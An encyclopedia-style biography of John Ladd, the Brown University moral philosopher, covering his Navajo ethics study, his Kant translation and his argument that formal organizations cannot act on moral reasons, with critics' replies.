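# John Ladd (1917–2011), moral philosopher at Brown University

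## Education and career at Brown University

John Ladd (1917–2011) was an American moral philosopher who joined the faculty of Brown University, in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1950 and worked there for most of his life. Philosophers and anthropologists know him for a 1957 book on the ethics of the Navajo, which he based on his own interviews. He also translated Kant's *Metaphysical Elements of Justice* (1965). Writers on business and professional ethics still discuss his 1970 paper on organizations and his later essays on professional codes and on computers.

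Most of these seemingly scattered subjects concern how people reason about what they ought to do, and what happens to that reasoning when a rulebook or an institution takes it over.

### Harvard, the Navy and the Five Cultures project

Ladd was born in Middletown, Connecticut, and earned his undergraduate and graduate degrees at Harvard. He served on minesweepers and submarines during the Second World War and retired from the Naval Reserve as a lieutenant commander, according to The Providence Journal's *John Ladd Obituary* (2011).

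Ladd also got the material for his first book through Harvard. He interviewed Navajo elders for the Comparative Study of Values in Five Cultures, a project run by the university's Laboratory of Social Relations. In *A Study of Values*, the anthropologist Vogt (1956) explained to general readers that five peoples with entirely different cultures lived in the same semi-arid region of western New Mexico, and that the researchers wanted to know how each people's values connected with its way of life. Because the five peoples lived on similar land, the land alone was a poor explanation for their differences.

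A philosopher on such a project does descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right and wrong, without judging whether they are correct. For example, an anthropologist might record that the people of a village condemn theft, along with the reasons they give. The record can be accurate even if the reasons are bad. In ordinary moral argument, by contrast, people try to find out whether theft is wrong and why.

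Ladd's paper "Value Judgments, Emotive Meaning, and Attitudes" (1949), the earliest in the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *John Ladd* page, is about metaethics, the study of what moral statements mean and whether and how they can be justified. Whether "lying is wrong" states a fact or only expresses the speaker's disapproval is a metaethical question, and one can ask it without deciding whether lying is wrong. "Emotive meaning" was a term used at the time for the second view, that moral words serve to express attitudes and stir them in others.

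The two studies are distinct but connected, because anyone describing another people's ethics has to decide which of that people's opinions about conduct are moral ones, as opposed to opinions about manners or prudence, for example. That decision already relies on some view of what a moral statement is.

### The department Ladd joined

When Ladd arrived in 1950, the chairman was Curt Ducasse, who had come to Brown in 1926, had run the department since 1930 and was a year from retirement. Ducasse was best known for his work in metaphysics, the theory of knowledge and aesthetics, and was particularly interested in causality and the nature of mind. In 1961 he also published a major study of paranormal phenomena, which he thought genuine, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *CJ Ducasse*. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor had joined the department in 1947. John Lenz followed Ladd in 1953 and Richard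 Schmitt in 1958. These dates come from Encyclopedia Brunoniana's *Philosophy*, a history of the subject at Brown.

Brown had long taught practical ethics. For most of the nineteenth century the university's presidents taught moral philosophy, and the 1890 catalogue promised particular attention to "Practical Ethics and casuistry" (casuistry is the reasoned treatment of hard individual cases). President William Faunce was still teaching a course in practical ethics in 1911. By the time Ladd came, however, the department was becoming known for other subjects. Brown University's *History of the Department* lists Ladd, Joel Feinberg and Wesley Salmon among the philosophers who renewed the department after the war, but identifies Chisholm as the central figure from the late 1950s into the early 1980s. Chisholm worked on the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of mind. In the mid-1960s three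 younger colleagues, Herbert Heidelberger, Jaegwon Kim and Ernest Sosa, sat in on his seminar every semester.

Brown University's *Ph.D.s Awarded, 1939-1969* lists Chisholm as adviser to fifteen dissertations and Ladd as adviser to three. Ladd's students were Charles Dyke, who wrote on the limits of political duties (1966), Burton Leiser, on custom and its relations to law (1968), and Robinson Grover, on the concept of political control (1969). Feinberg was the colleague whose interests were closest to Ladd's. He had supervised a dissertation on the nature and justification of punishment by 1960, and he supervised one on metaethics in 1962. Moral and political philosophy had a place at Brown in these years, but most graduate students came for other subjects. Ladd never chaired the department.

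In 1958, the year after the Navajo book came out, Ladd went to Oxford on a Guggenheim Fellowship to study the nature of reasoning in ethics. Charles Baylis, who had taught logic and ethics at Brown from 1927 and had since moved to Duke, also won one of that year's philosophy fellowships for work on ethics.

In 2021 Ronald Loui, a computer scientist, wrote in the guest book of Ladd's Providence obituary that Ladd's view of "defeasible reasoning" had put him well ahead of everyone else in the United States. Defeasible reasoning reaches conclusions that hold unless some further fact defeats them. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon should do so, unless they come across an accident on the way and are the only person able to help. A guest book tribute is thin evidence of influence, but this one is specific and comes from outside philosophy departments.

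Ladd also taught at Harvard, the University of Göttingen in Germany and Smith College in Massachusetts (Brown Alumni Magazine, *Obituaries*, 2011).

### Offices in two learned societies

Ladd was secretary-treasurer of the American Society for Political and Legal Philosophy for thirteen years and later its president. The political theorist Carl Friedrich had founded the society in 1955 to bring philosophers together with lawyers and political scientists. Its members choose a topic each year, hold a conference on it, and publish the papers with commentaries in a yearbook called *Nomos*, after the broadest Greek word for law. Ladd left the society a bequest, which it still acknowledges along with support from seven universities.

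Ladd's early papers, on value judgments and free will, appeared in general philosophy journals. He later published in the society's yearbook, *Nomos*, contributing "Legal and Moral Obligation" (1970), "The Ethics of Participation" (1975), in a volume on participation in politics, and "Politics and Religion in America: The Enigma of Pluralism" (1988). The society's lawyers, political scientists and philosophers chose a topic each year, which encouraged contributors to write about institutions. Running the society's affairs for thirteen years plausibly helped turn Ladd from the analysis of moral language to the questions about law, politics and organizations that filled the second half of his career. The dissertations he supervised in the late 1960s are further evidence of this shift.

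Ladd was the first chairman of the Committee on Philosophy and Medicine of the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for philosophers in the United States. This was the association post most relevant to his work at Brown, but he also served on its executive committee and its committee on computers.

### Teaching

After Ladd died, the alumni magazine published letters from former students describing his classes. They included letters from Trueblood and Cox (2011), in *Philosophy and Life*, and a longer one from Scott Berman, who graduated in 1980 and became a psychiatrist. People who write to a magazine about a dead teacher usually liked him, so the praise needs some discounting, but the details of how he ran a course are fairly exact.

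Mark Trueblood, a physics major in the late 1960s, took Ladd's courses Ethics and Metaethics while struggling to decide whether to tell his draft board that he was a conscientious objector. He wrote that the courses helped him with that struggle and persuaded him that philosophy had practical uses. He remembered Ladd as a quiet teacher who put up with his endless questions in class. Metaethics may have helped, even though it doesn't deal with particular decisions, because someone defending a moral conviction to a draft board might want to know what kind of claim he is making and what could justify it.

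His predicament also illustrates Kant's distinction between autonomy, which is acting on principles one gives oneself, and heteronomy, which is acting on rules imposed from outside. Ladd's later work relies heavily on this distinction. A student who refuses to fight because he has concluded that nobody may kill acts autonomously, while one who refuses only because his church forbids it, or who serves only because the draft board orders it, acts heteronomously.

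Kant held that a principle one gives oneself must be one that a person could will everyone to act on, so autonomy does not mean doing as one likes. Heteronomous conduct need not be bad, since an obedient person and an autonomous person may do exactly the same thing and differ in where their reasons come from. Ladd had already written on a related subject in 1963, when he published a fifty-page essay on the desire to do one's duty for its own sake, a motive at the center of Kant's ethics.

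According to the Providence obituary, Ladd strongly supported student protests during the Vietnam War and advocated diversity at Brown. In the classroom, he seems to have kept his opinions largely to himself. Berman, who took his bioethics seminar in the autumn of 1977, recalled that Ladd cared little whether students knew his own views and wanted them to learn "how to think, not what to think."

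The seminar met for three hours one evening a week, and students had to come ready to argue and to revise their positions. Ladd graded only satisfactory or no credit, so that students would work out of curiosity. He set a single assignment, a paper on a moral issue in medicine. Berman had entered Brown on a seven-year medical track and found the required science lectures uninspired. He spent much of his winter break working on the paper in the Rutgers library, and he changed his major from biology to biomedical ethics. When several students had papers accepted for a bioethics conference, Ladd gave a party where they could rehearse them.

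Berman took the metaethics course too, as a senior, and admitted that it was far beyond him. He and a friend spent eight hours of one spring day in a Providence park going through the possible meanings of the word "good". That year he also had to choose between writing an honors thesis in bioethics and volunteering at the advocate's office of the state's Institute of Mental Health. The physician on his advisory team opposed the volunteering, but Ladd told him to do whatever had meaning for him at the time.

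### The biomedical ethics program

According to the Providence obituary, Ladd founded Brown's program in biomedical ethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and was its first chair. The alumni magazine also names him as first chair. However, Bioethics Today's *RIP*, a farewell to bioethics at Brown, credits the philosopher Dan Brock with starting what it calls the very first undergraduate "bioethics major".

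Brock joined the philosophy department in 1969, nineteen years after Ladd. He later directed Brown's Center for Biomedical Ethics, served as staff philosopher to a presidential commission on medical ethics in 1981, and left the university in 2002, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Dan W. Brock*. By then he was far better known in the field than Ladd, so an outsider looking back could easily credit him with founding the program. Berman's letter partly supports the obituaries, since it describes Ladd teaching the seminar in 1977 and a student moving into the biomedical ethics major because of it. The most likely reading is that Ladd set up the program and chaired it first, and that Brock, who was on the faculty throughout and may well have helped at the start, later gave it its national reputation.

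Ladd lived to see Brown close its biomedical ethics program. The university said it could find no viable candidate for the chair. In February 2006, Kelly, Conaty and Forin (2006) attacked the decision in *Pulling the plug on biomedical ethics*, an article in the student newspaper. They argued that the field had many able people in medicine, philosophy and law, and that Brown should not hold out for someone of international renown, since Brock had gained his only while teaching there.

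### Retirement and last post

Ladd retired in 1987, the same year as Chisholm. He then served as acting director of the Center for the Study of Race and Ethnicity in America, a new body at Brown for research and teaching on African Americans, Asian Americans, Latinos and Native Americans.

The dates of Ladd's term as acting director have to be inferred from other dates. Brown University News Bureau's *Miller named director of Center for Race and Ethnicity in America* (1995) dates the center's founding to 1988 and lists the historian Rhett Jones as director from 1990. CSREA's *About*, on the center's own website, gives 1986 as the founding year. The 1995 release was written much closer to the event, and 1988 fits better with Ladd having already retired when he took over the new center. With either founding year, his term must fall between 1987 and 1990.

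Ladd served on Brown's regular faculty for thirty-seven years, from his arrival in 1950 to his retirement in 1987. Both obituaries describe him as a professor there for more than fifty years, a figure that is correct only if it includes the time after he retired, when he ran the center for a while and continued to publish. Counted that way, his connection with the university lasted about sixty years. The obituaries use the same phrase and probably both drew on the same account from the family, so their agreement is weak evidence for the larger figure.

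Ladd died at home on February 6, 2011, at the age of 93.

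## The study of Navajo ethics, 1957

In *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), Ladd tried to show that an outsider could describe another society's moral code with scientific rigor and objectivity. This is difficult because anyone describing another people's ethics brings their own moral opinions. A visitor who thinks morality is mostly about honesty, sex and violence will ask about those subjects, and the resulting description will reflect the visitor's own morality.

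The book has three parts. Ladd first presents a general theory of descriptive ethics, then a general theory of ethical discourse (how people tell one another what they ought to do and why), and finally turns to the Navajo. This last part tests a method that he offered to anthropologists for use elsewhere, especially among peoples without writing.

The dispute over emotive meaning, the subject of Ladd's 1949 paper, affects what a fieldworker needs to record. If "stealing is wrong" only expresses the speaker's disapproval, a list of what people approve and disapprove of fully describes their ethics. If moral statements also guide conduct and speakers can support them with reasons, the list is incomplete because it omits those reasons, which Ladd includes in a moral code.

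### Picking out the moral statements

Fieldworkers who separate a people's moral opinions from the rest by subject take their list of subjects from their own society, counting killing, stealing and broken promises as moral matters and greetings and dress as manners. Traditional Navajo custom forbids a man to look at his mother-in-law. An American visitor would probably classify this as etiquette. If Navajos took it as seriously as the rule against theft, the visitor would have misdescribed their ethics from the start.

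A material definition of morality identifies moral rules by their subject matter, while a formal definition identifies them by the role they play in people's thinking. Ladd leaned toward a formal definition, as the word "structure" in his title suggests. Such a definition leaves open what the Navajo have moral rules about. He drew on the analytical philosophy of the time, which studied what people use moral language to do and how one imperative can follow from another.

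The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) recounts a reply to emotivism in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that moral words have shared criteria, just as "rude" does, and that not just anything could count as a virtue or an obligation. If Foot is right, a purely formal definition of morality may let in rules that have nothing to do with it.

Defenders of deep moral disagreement can reply that a large moral difference remains whether courage is defined broadly or narrowly. If courage means facing a difficulty for the sake of some good, nearly everyone values it, but warriors and pacifists will call quite different actions courageous. Pacifists may not value it at all if it means a soldier's virtue in the face of death. A fieldworker who took the word "courage" as evidence of moral agreement would miss this difference.

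Donald Davidson's work on translation raises a harder problem for Ladd's project. Davidson held that a translator has to assume that foreign speakers share most of the translator's beliefs. If a people seemed to have dozens of false beliefs about trees, the sensible conclusion would be that the word translated as "tree" means something else. Davidson thought the same was true of moral words. If so, an outsider can't describe a foreign ethics without reading in some of their own, because translating its moral words requires assuming some agreement.

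One answer to Davidson's argument is that moral words are more like "amusing" than like "tree". People differ widely in what makes them laugh, and nobody takes this as a sign of mistranslation. Another is that the argument covers only very basic moral beliefs, so people could still disagree seriously about the rest. Ladd could accept the argument within that limit and still use his method to study the more particular rules and the reasons people give for them.

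### From a rule to the principle behind it

Ladd also had to infer the principles that support particular rules. The logic of imperatives is useful here because no imperative follows from facts alone, a point the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had made well known by the 1950s. "Drive slowly" does not follow from "the road is icy" without a second premise, such as "avoid crashing", which people usually leave unsaid because everyone present accepts it.

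A fieldworker could use this in an invented case where an elder says that a man should not gamble because he will lose his sheep. The elder's reason is a prediction, so some unspoken prescription must connect it to the advice. The prescription might be "do not make yourself poor" or, since the sheep feed the family, "do not let your family go hungry". To find out, the fieldworker can ask about a man with no family. If the elder replies that such a man may do as he likes with his sheep, the rule was about the family. If the elder still condemns the gambling because the man will end up poor, the first reading seems more likely.

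The unspoken premise is a hypothesis about what the speaker accepts, and the speaker's answers to further questions can count against it. The procedure also shows why a list of rules is a poor guide to a people's ethics. Two societies may both forbid gambling, one to protect families and the other because it believes gambling offends the gods, and a traveler who recorded only the prohibition would think they agreed.

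### A prudential code

Ladd concluded that the Navajo code rests largely on prudence. The reasons for its rules were the consequences for the person who kept or broke them. Such a code can still require considerable concern for others. A man who depends on his relatives and neighbors has a strong interest in their welfare, and if he refuses to help them, he can expect no help when he needs it. In practice, he may be as generous as someone who believes in generosity for its own sake.

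For Kant, a rule that someone follows only for his own advantage is not a moral rule. A strictly Kantian fieldworker would therefore have had to report that the Navajo had prudence instead of ethics, but that conclusion seems to reflect Kant's definition more than a discovery about the Navajo. A formal approach avoids this problem but needs another way to distinguish moral advice from merely shrewd advice. Advice on getting a good price for wool also appeals to the listener's advantage, and nobody would put it in a moral code. The finding that Navajo ethics is prudential therefore depends on how well that distinction is drawn.

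Some of the prudence in Ladd's reconstruction may also have come from the interviews. Parents in many societies tell children that liars get caught, without believing that this is what makes lying wrong. Elders explaining their rules to a visiting philosopher might well have chosen reasons that would make sense to anybody, such as self-interest. A reconstruction based on stated reasons describes the arguments people use to persuade others, which may not be the convictions they act on.

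### A few elders and a whole people

Ladd printed the complete transcript of his field notes in an appendix so that readers could compare them with the principles he attributed to the Navajo. This guards against careless interpretation but does little to address the choice of people to interview.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several general objections to evidence of this kind. Observers may have preconceptions from their discipline or politics. Even a fair observer may have trouble finding out what a society's values are, because people deceive themselves and often fail to live by what they believe. Elders are especially likely to describe how people should behave, and a visitor could easily mistake this for the morality that most people live by.

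Another objection is that anthropologists have treated cultures as separate, uniform and unchanging, when most contain dissenters, borrow from their neighbors and change over time. The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams developed this criticism in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). In her view, the members of a society argue about what their own morality requires, so no informant can simply report it. The objection partly applies to Ladd. The Navajos in the Harvard project shared their part of New Mexico with four other peoples, and younger Navajos, or those who had served in the war, may have disagreed with the elders on many points. Ladd's evidence is best read as an account of how some respected older Navajos reasoned about conduct around 1950.

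Ladd may also have supplied a system that the speakers did not have, as a remark by the Harvard anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn suggests. Kluckhohn, whom a library record lists as a contributor to Ladd's book, wrote that under the old conditions of life "Navahos did not need to orient themselves in terms of abstract morality" (quoted in Walford, *The First Step*, 1992). They behaved one way toward fellow Navajos and another toward outsiders. Kluckhohn thought abstract standards become necessary in a large society like modern America, where people constantly deal with others they never see.

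If Kluckhohn was right, a set of general principles from which Navajo rules follow may be more the philosopher's work than the Navajos'. A defender of Ladd could reply that people can reason consistently from principles they have never stated, much as they speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. That reply is reasonable but limited, because a linguist can test a proposed grammar on thousands of new sentences from many speakers. Ladd had far fewer judgments, and several sets of principles might have fitted them equally well.

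Later scholarship gives another reason for caution about interviews. Vecsey (2015), in *Navajo Morals and Myths, Ethics and Ethicists*, begins with a Western observer who, more than a century ago, saw that the Navajo had an effective morality but could find it expressed only in myths whose characters behave in contradictory ways. Scholars spent much of the twentieth century mapping Navajo values, myths, and the situations in which Navajos make ethical decisions. Vecsey also writes about Sunny Dooley, a contemporary Navajo storyteller who uses traditional mythology to make ethical judgments about her people's present conditions. Her stories deal with conflicts that people have to face but will never resolve.

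Dooley works in a different period and is not replying to Ladd, but her stories are hard to fit into his picture. Reconstructing a code means looking for principles that support rules and treating contradiction as a fault to remove. In Dooley's storytelling, contradiction is part of what the listener is supposed to understand. Someone who asked her for a rule and a reason might get an answer but would miss much of the ethics.

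Anthropologists have recently returned to Ladd with a related worry. Csordas (2014), in *Afterword*, compares the Navajo moral code with Brandt's account of Hopi ethics, partly so that colleagues who have taken up morality don't repeat earlier work. Csordas uses the comparison to question whether anthropologists of the 1950s could validly treat morality as a cultural system, and contrasts a moral code, which an observer describes from outside, with moral experience, which a person has in the first person. For example, a code that includes a man's duty to help his brother would not record the guilt he feels when he has failed to help.

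In *Morality as a Cultural System?*, Csordas asks whether studying morality separately brings anthropologists closer to people's experience or takes them further from it. He also complains that current anthropological approaches pay little attention to evil because they assume people recognize moral challenges and want to make the best choice. He is criticizing more recent work than Ladd's, but the complaint applies fairly well to an ethics of prudent advice, which is meant for people who want to live well and offers much less insight into someone who means to do harm.

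### Brandt, the Hopi and relativism

Richard Brandt, another American moral philosopher, published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954, three years before Ladd's book. Brandt lived for a time among the Hopi of Arizona. Both men did their own ethnography at a time when most philosophers who wanted facts about foreign morals relied on anthropologists. Ladd mainly wanted to work out how a moral code fits together, while Brandt was more directly concerned with whether anthropology could help settle the truth of ethical relativism.

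Brandt had asked in 1952 whether "qualified persons" could disagree in their ethical attitudes. He warned that "bare information about intercultural differences in ethical opinion or attitude" would not answer the question, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* quotes. Two peoples may seem to disagree about morals when they disagree only about facts. For example, a people that kills its aged parents because it believes they enter the next life in the physical condition they die in may care about parents as much as anyone else does.

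One of Brandt's Hopi cases comes close to the evidence he wanted. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults did not seriously object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, for instance that birds feel no pain, but found none. The case seems to show a difference in attitude that facts would not remove. But he may have missed the relevant belief, or the Hopi may never have thought hard about the birds, in which case they might not count as "qualified" on the subject.

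The Hopi were not relativists. Some of them complained of Brandt's "hard questions" and were amazed when he suggested that ethical questions might have no right answer.

Anthropologists were also debating moral relativism. Students of Franz Boas, including Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, had argued for forms of it, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this position conflates two theses. Descriptive moral relativism holds that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that the disagreements matter much more than the agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. Descriptive relativism could be true even if metaethical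 relativism is false, because people might still be able to settle their disagreements by reasoning.

Ladd's study gives limited support to descriptive relativism, because it covers only one people and because how much societies disagree depends on whether one compares their rules or their reasons. A Navajo elder and a Kantian may agree that theft is wrong but disagree deeply about why. The elder condemns it because it brings trouble on the thief, the Kantian because nobody could will that everyone steal. Conversely, peoples who share a concern for human welfare may adopt different rules because they live in different circumstances. Ladd made both possibilities easier to see by recording reasons along with rules, which is probably his study's most useful contribution to the debate.

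Paul Diesing reviewed Ladd's book in *Philosophy of Science* (Diesing (1957), in *Book Review*), but few philosophers followed Ladd and Brandt in doing fieldwork. Empirical research by philosophers became prominent only about half a century later, with experimental philosophy, which mostly uses surveys and experiments. Surveys can reach many more people than Ladd could, but they seldom let researchers keep asking one person to justify each reason they give.

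Ladd returned to the subject in 1973 as editor of *Ethical Relativism*, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a collection of philosophical and anthropological essays on descriptive and metaethical relativism. In his introduction he defined ethical relativism as the doctrine that the rightness and wrongness of actions varies from society to society, and that no absolute moral standards bind all people at all times. Fieldwork records what people believe to be right, so the Navajo interviews could support relativism in this sense only with a further argument that a society's beliefs make actions right or wrong for its members.

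## Kant's theory of justice and the critique of formal organizations

Ladd published his translation of Kant's *Metaphysical Elements of Justice* in 1965 and his best-known paper, on the morality of organizations, in 1970. The two works share a theme. Kant thought that law concerns only outward conduct, so a person can fully obey it out of fear or self-interest. Ladd came to think that people who make decisions for companies and government agencies also work under a standard that ignores their moral convictions, with much worse results.

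### Translating Kant on law

Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) has two parts, and Ladd translated the first. Byrd and Hruschka explain in *Kant's Doctrine of Right* that Kant saw law and ethics as two parts of moral philosophy. The part on law deals with duties that other people may force someone to perform, such as repaying a loan. The part on ethics deals with virtue, which cannot be forced because it depends on a person's aims and motives. A debtor who pays only because he fears the court has done everything the law requires, but Kant would not call him virtuous.

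In 1965 Ladd left out Kant's discussions of contracts, marriage and the family. He restored them in the second edition, *Metaphysical Elements of Justice* (1999), and asked in a longer introduction what Kant's idea of marriage implies about the status of women. He also revised the text to follow a 1986 German edition that rearranged Kant's paragraphs. For example, section 44 in the traditional numbering now comes before section 43. The German political philosopher Georg Geismann objected to this in a 2003 review, reprinted in Geismann (2010), *Kant und kein Ende*. Scholars had not generally accepted the new arrangement, and Ladd adopted almost all of it, which makes his version hard to use alongside others.

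In his introduction, Ladd presents Kant as a radical and an egalitarian. He bases a person's right to liberty on their being an autonomous moral being. On this reading, nobody can have a greater right to freedom by birth or rank, because everyone has the same capacity for autonomy. Geismann thought it was a mistake to base the right on moral autonomy. Kant wrote that the concept of an external right comes entirely from people's freedom in their outward relations. People share a limited world and can get in each other's way, and law settles who may do what, whatever their motives.

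*Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals* takes the separation further, arguing that Kant held two conflicting views of how law relates to morality, and that law is not part of morality as his categorical imperative defines it. Ladd's reading still has some support in the text, where Kant said that freedom is the only right people are born with and that they have it simply because they are human.

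### "Justice" or "right"

The German word *Recht* can mean law, justice, or what is right, and English has no single word for all of these. Under Kant's universal principle of *Recht*, roughly, an action conforms to *Recht* if everyone's freedom of choice can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. Ladd called this the "universal principle of justice". Mary Gregor translated *Recht* as "right" in her version, *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1996), and William Hastie used "law" in the title of his 1887 version, *Philosophy of Law*.

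A rich man who walks past a beggar doesn't interfere with the beggar's freedom, so his conduct satisfies Kant's principle. Kant meant only that nobody may force the man to give. The man would still have failed in his duty to help others, which belongs to ethics. Readers of Ladd's translation may instead conclude that Kant saw nothing unjust in great inequality, while readers of Gregor's may conclude that he thought it morally right to ignore the beggar.

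Kant's discussion of equity shows the difficulty with "justice" most clearly. In his example, a servant agrees to a year's wages, and by the time the money is due it has lost much of its value. Most English speakers would call paying only the agreed sum unjust. Kant holds that the servant has a claim in equity but no strict right, since no judge could tell from the contract how much more to award.

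Ladd's choice of "justice" to translate *Recht* has some basis in Kant's vocabulary. In preparatory notes that Geismann quotes, Kant described his theory of *Recht* as *doctrina iusti*, the doctrine of what is just, although he also called it *ius*, the ordinary Latin word for law. *Gerechtigkeit bei Kant* points out that the work seems to deal only with private and public law, yet it calls the institution of the state "public justice". "Justice" therefore reads well in passages about courts and the state. "Right" is probably safer for the universal principle, because it keeps the connection with the rights people hold against each other.

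Ladd wanted a translation that people without German could follow, and he told serious students to consult the original. Geismann checked samples of the second edition and found that most of the changes were improvements, but he also found errors. Kant described actions as *Facta*, meaning deeds, for which a free agent has to answer. Ladd's first edition had "in fact" and his second "as facts", which loses the idea of responsibility, since a fact need not be anyone's deed.

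Kant also held that *Recht* carries an entitlement to use force. Stopping a kidnapper restricts the kidnapper's freedom, but it removes an obstacle to the victim's, so it is consistent with freedom for all. Ladd wrote about how the law's power to compel relates to moral duty in "Legal and Moral Obligation", the opening essay of the 1970 *Nomos* volume on political and legal obligation. A legislature can create a legal obligation by passing a statute, but that does not settle whether anyone has a moral obligation to obey it. People who work for organizations face a similar gap between their official duties and their moral ones.

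### The argument about organizations

In *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970), published in *The Monist*, Ladd argued that certain features of how organizations make decisions are incompatible with ordinary moral principles. A formal organization is a body, such as a company or agency, with set goals, offices and procedures. Ladd based his account of how these bodies work largely on the theory of administration, especially the work of the American social scientist Herbert Simon.

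Ladd first argued that official decisions belong to the organization and not to the individuals who work them out. When an official approves a budget, people say that the agency approved it. The official's private aims are irrelevant, and a successor in the same post should decide the same way on the same information.

Under what Ladd called the ideal of rationality, an organization's decision counts as rational only if it serves the organization's goals. He compared this ideal to the rules of a game. A chess player who moves a bishop like a rook is no longer playing chess. Similarly, an official who says a decision would be unkind hasn't given a reason that counts in organizational decision-making, unless the unkindness would obstruct the organization's goals.

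Moral considerations can still affect the outcome, but only as facts about what will work. If a dishonest policy would make staff resign or customers stop buying, a competent official takes that into account, just as he would the price of steel. Ladd inferred that it makes no sense to expect honesty or consideration from an organization for their own sake, and that an organization can't have moral obligations and isn't a moral person.

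He also inferred that organizations have no moral rights. Kant's limits on coercion protect persons, so on Ladd's view the public can force a company to change without morally wronging it. But the company's employees and owners do have rights, and a careless regulation can wrong them.

In a constructed example, a manager at a company that makes gas heaters learns that a valve sometimes leaks carbon monoxide. A better valve costs $8, so using it in the 200,000 heaters the company plans to make would cost $1.6 million. With the old valve, the company expects ten serious injuries and about $1 million in claims. If the company's only goal is profit, the manager should keep the old valve.

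Now suppose the sales department predicts that newspapers will report the injuries and that public anger will cost the company another $900,000. Keeping the old valve now costs $1.9 million, so the manager should replace it. The public's moral judgment has changed the decision, but only as a forecast of lost sales, and the injuries to ten people never count in themselves. If the company could keep the injuries quiet, the old valve would again be the rational choice.

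The manager would never install such a heater in a friend's house, but at work he has to use a standard under which the friend's safety has no independent weight. Ladd thought this dilemma was one source of alienation in industrial society, because people spend much of their lives doing things for reasons they don't accept as their own. In Kant's terms, their conduct at work is heteronomous. They can't easily give up either standard, since modern life depends on large organizations and people remain moral persons at work. Ladd called this "an ideological challenge that desperately needs to be met".

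### French and the corporation as a moral person

The American philosopher Peter French accepted much of Ladd's starting point but reached the opposite conclusion, that a corporation can be a full member of the moral community. He argued for this in a 1979 paper and later in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). Axeman's *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* (1990) sets out French's argument and the main objections to it.

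French relied on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which includes its lines of authority and its rules for recognizing when a decision is the corporation's own. In the heater example, an engineer writes a report, the finance department works out the costs, and a vice president signs the order. Perhaps none of them wants anyone to get hurt, and each may have private reasons for going along. If they followed the company's procedures and acted on its policy, French would say that the company intentionally kept the old valve for reasons of its own. For him, whatever can act intentionally is a moral person and can bear moral responsibility.

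The philosopher Manuel Velasquez replied that responsibility requires a guilty mind and a wrongful act in the same agent. A person forms an intention and carries it out with their own body, but a company has neither a mind nor a body, and its employees do all the planning and acting. Axeman agreed and concluded that French's talk of corporate intentions is only metaphorical.

This objection may be too demanding. People routinely explain what companies do by their policies, and such explanations often predict conduct better than facts about any one employee. But even if corporations have intentions, French's argument doesn't refute Ladd, because organizations as Ladd described them already pursue goals and choose means to them. Ladd denied that they can act on moral reasons, and an agent might have intentions without being able to do that.

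### Donaldson on structure

Thomas Donaldson, an American philosopher of business, addressed this more directly in *Corporations and Morality* (1982). He used the name "structural restraint view" for the claim that a corporation's structure prevents it from acting on moral reasons. He also disagreed with French, because he didn't think having intentions was enough for moral agency. He thought a corporation had to be able to use moral reasons in its decisions, and that its decision process had to control its policies and rules as well as its outward acts.

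A company could plausibly meet both conditions. The heater company might require its safety committee to ask whether customers would knowingly accept a risk, and let the committee stop production whatever the cost. It might also let the committee rewrite the rules that led to the bad valve.

Ladd could reply that a company that adopts safety has made it one more organizational goal, which can give way to other goals or be dropped by next year's board. A hospital or charity has an admirable purpose, yet its officials may still find it efficient to deceive donors. This reply works well if the company merely adds "safety" to a list of targets, but less well if it adopts a fixed rule against selling products it knows to be dangerous. Such a rule limits how the company may pursue its goals, and people commonly give moral principles the same role in their own lives. To exclude the rule, Ladd would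 have to insist that anything an organization adopts becomes a goal. His conclusion would then follow from his definition of an organization and reveal little about actual companies.

*Seeing the elephant*, an article on corporate moral agency, argues from the perspective of organizational research that business ethicists have been so preoccupied with natural persons that they have trouble seeing how organizations really work. Ladd never treated organizations as people, but the demand for realism applies to him as well. Departments compete, goals conflict and officials bargain, so the manager of the heater company may have more room for moral argument than the ideal of rationality allows. Ladd did call it an ideal, however, and employees can feel pressure to meet it even where nobody fully does.

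### Goodpaster and the corporate conscience

Kenneth Goodpaster, who taught at Harvard Business School, wanted managers to hold company policy to the standards they would use for a responsible individual. He called this moral projection. He and John Matthews identified rationality and respect as two marks of moral responsibility that a company could share with a person. Rationality includes thinking through alternatives and their results, and respect means concern for the effects on others.

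Goodpaster began *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility* (1983) with a real case that resembles the heater example. Three girls died in Indiana in 1978 after a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car exploded. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first such prosecution of a company in American history. Prosecution witnesses said Ford's engineers knew of the danger and decided against changes because of the cost. Ford's lawyers replied that no comparable small car could have survived the crash, and the jury acquitted the company.

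The maximum fine was $30,000. Under Ladd's ideal of rationality, that small a fine would hardly affect a large manufacturer's decision, but a conviction would have mattered more because of its effect on the civil suits.

Goodpaster distinguished three meanings of "responsible": having caused something, having the duties of a role, and being someone who can be trusted to judge with integrity and concern for others. Ladd could accept that companies cause harm and have legal duties. He and Goodpaster disagreed about whether a company can be responsible in the third sense. Goodpaster remarked that most people would feel uneasy about someone who believed in honesty because it is advantageous, but on Ladd's account an organization can be honest only for that reason.

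This position is in some tension with Ladd's earlier book, where he counted the prudential Navajo code as a moral code. If advice that appeals to a person's own advantage can belong to ethics, it isn't obvious why an organization's prudence can't. Ladd could reply that describing a people's ethics differs from endorsing it, and that a Navajo elder can revise what he wants from life, whereas an official has to take the organization's goals as given. The second difference would disappear if officials could revise those goals for moral reasons, as Donaldson required.

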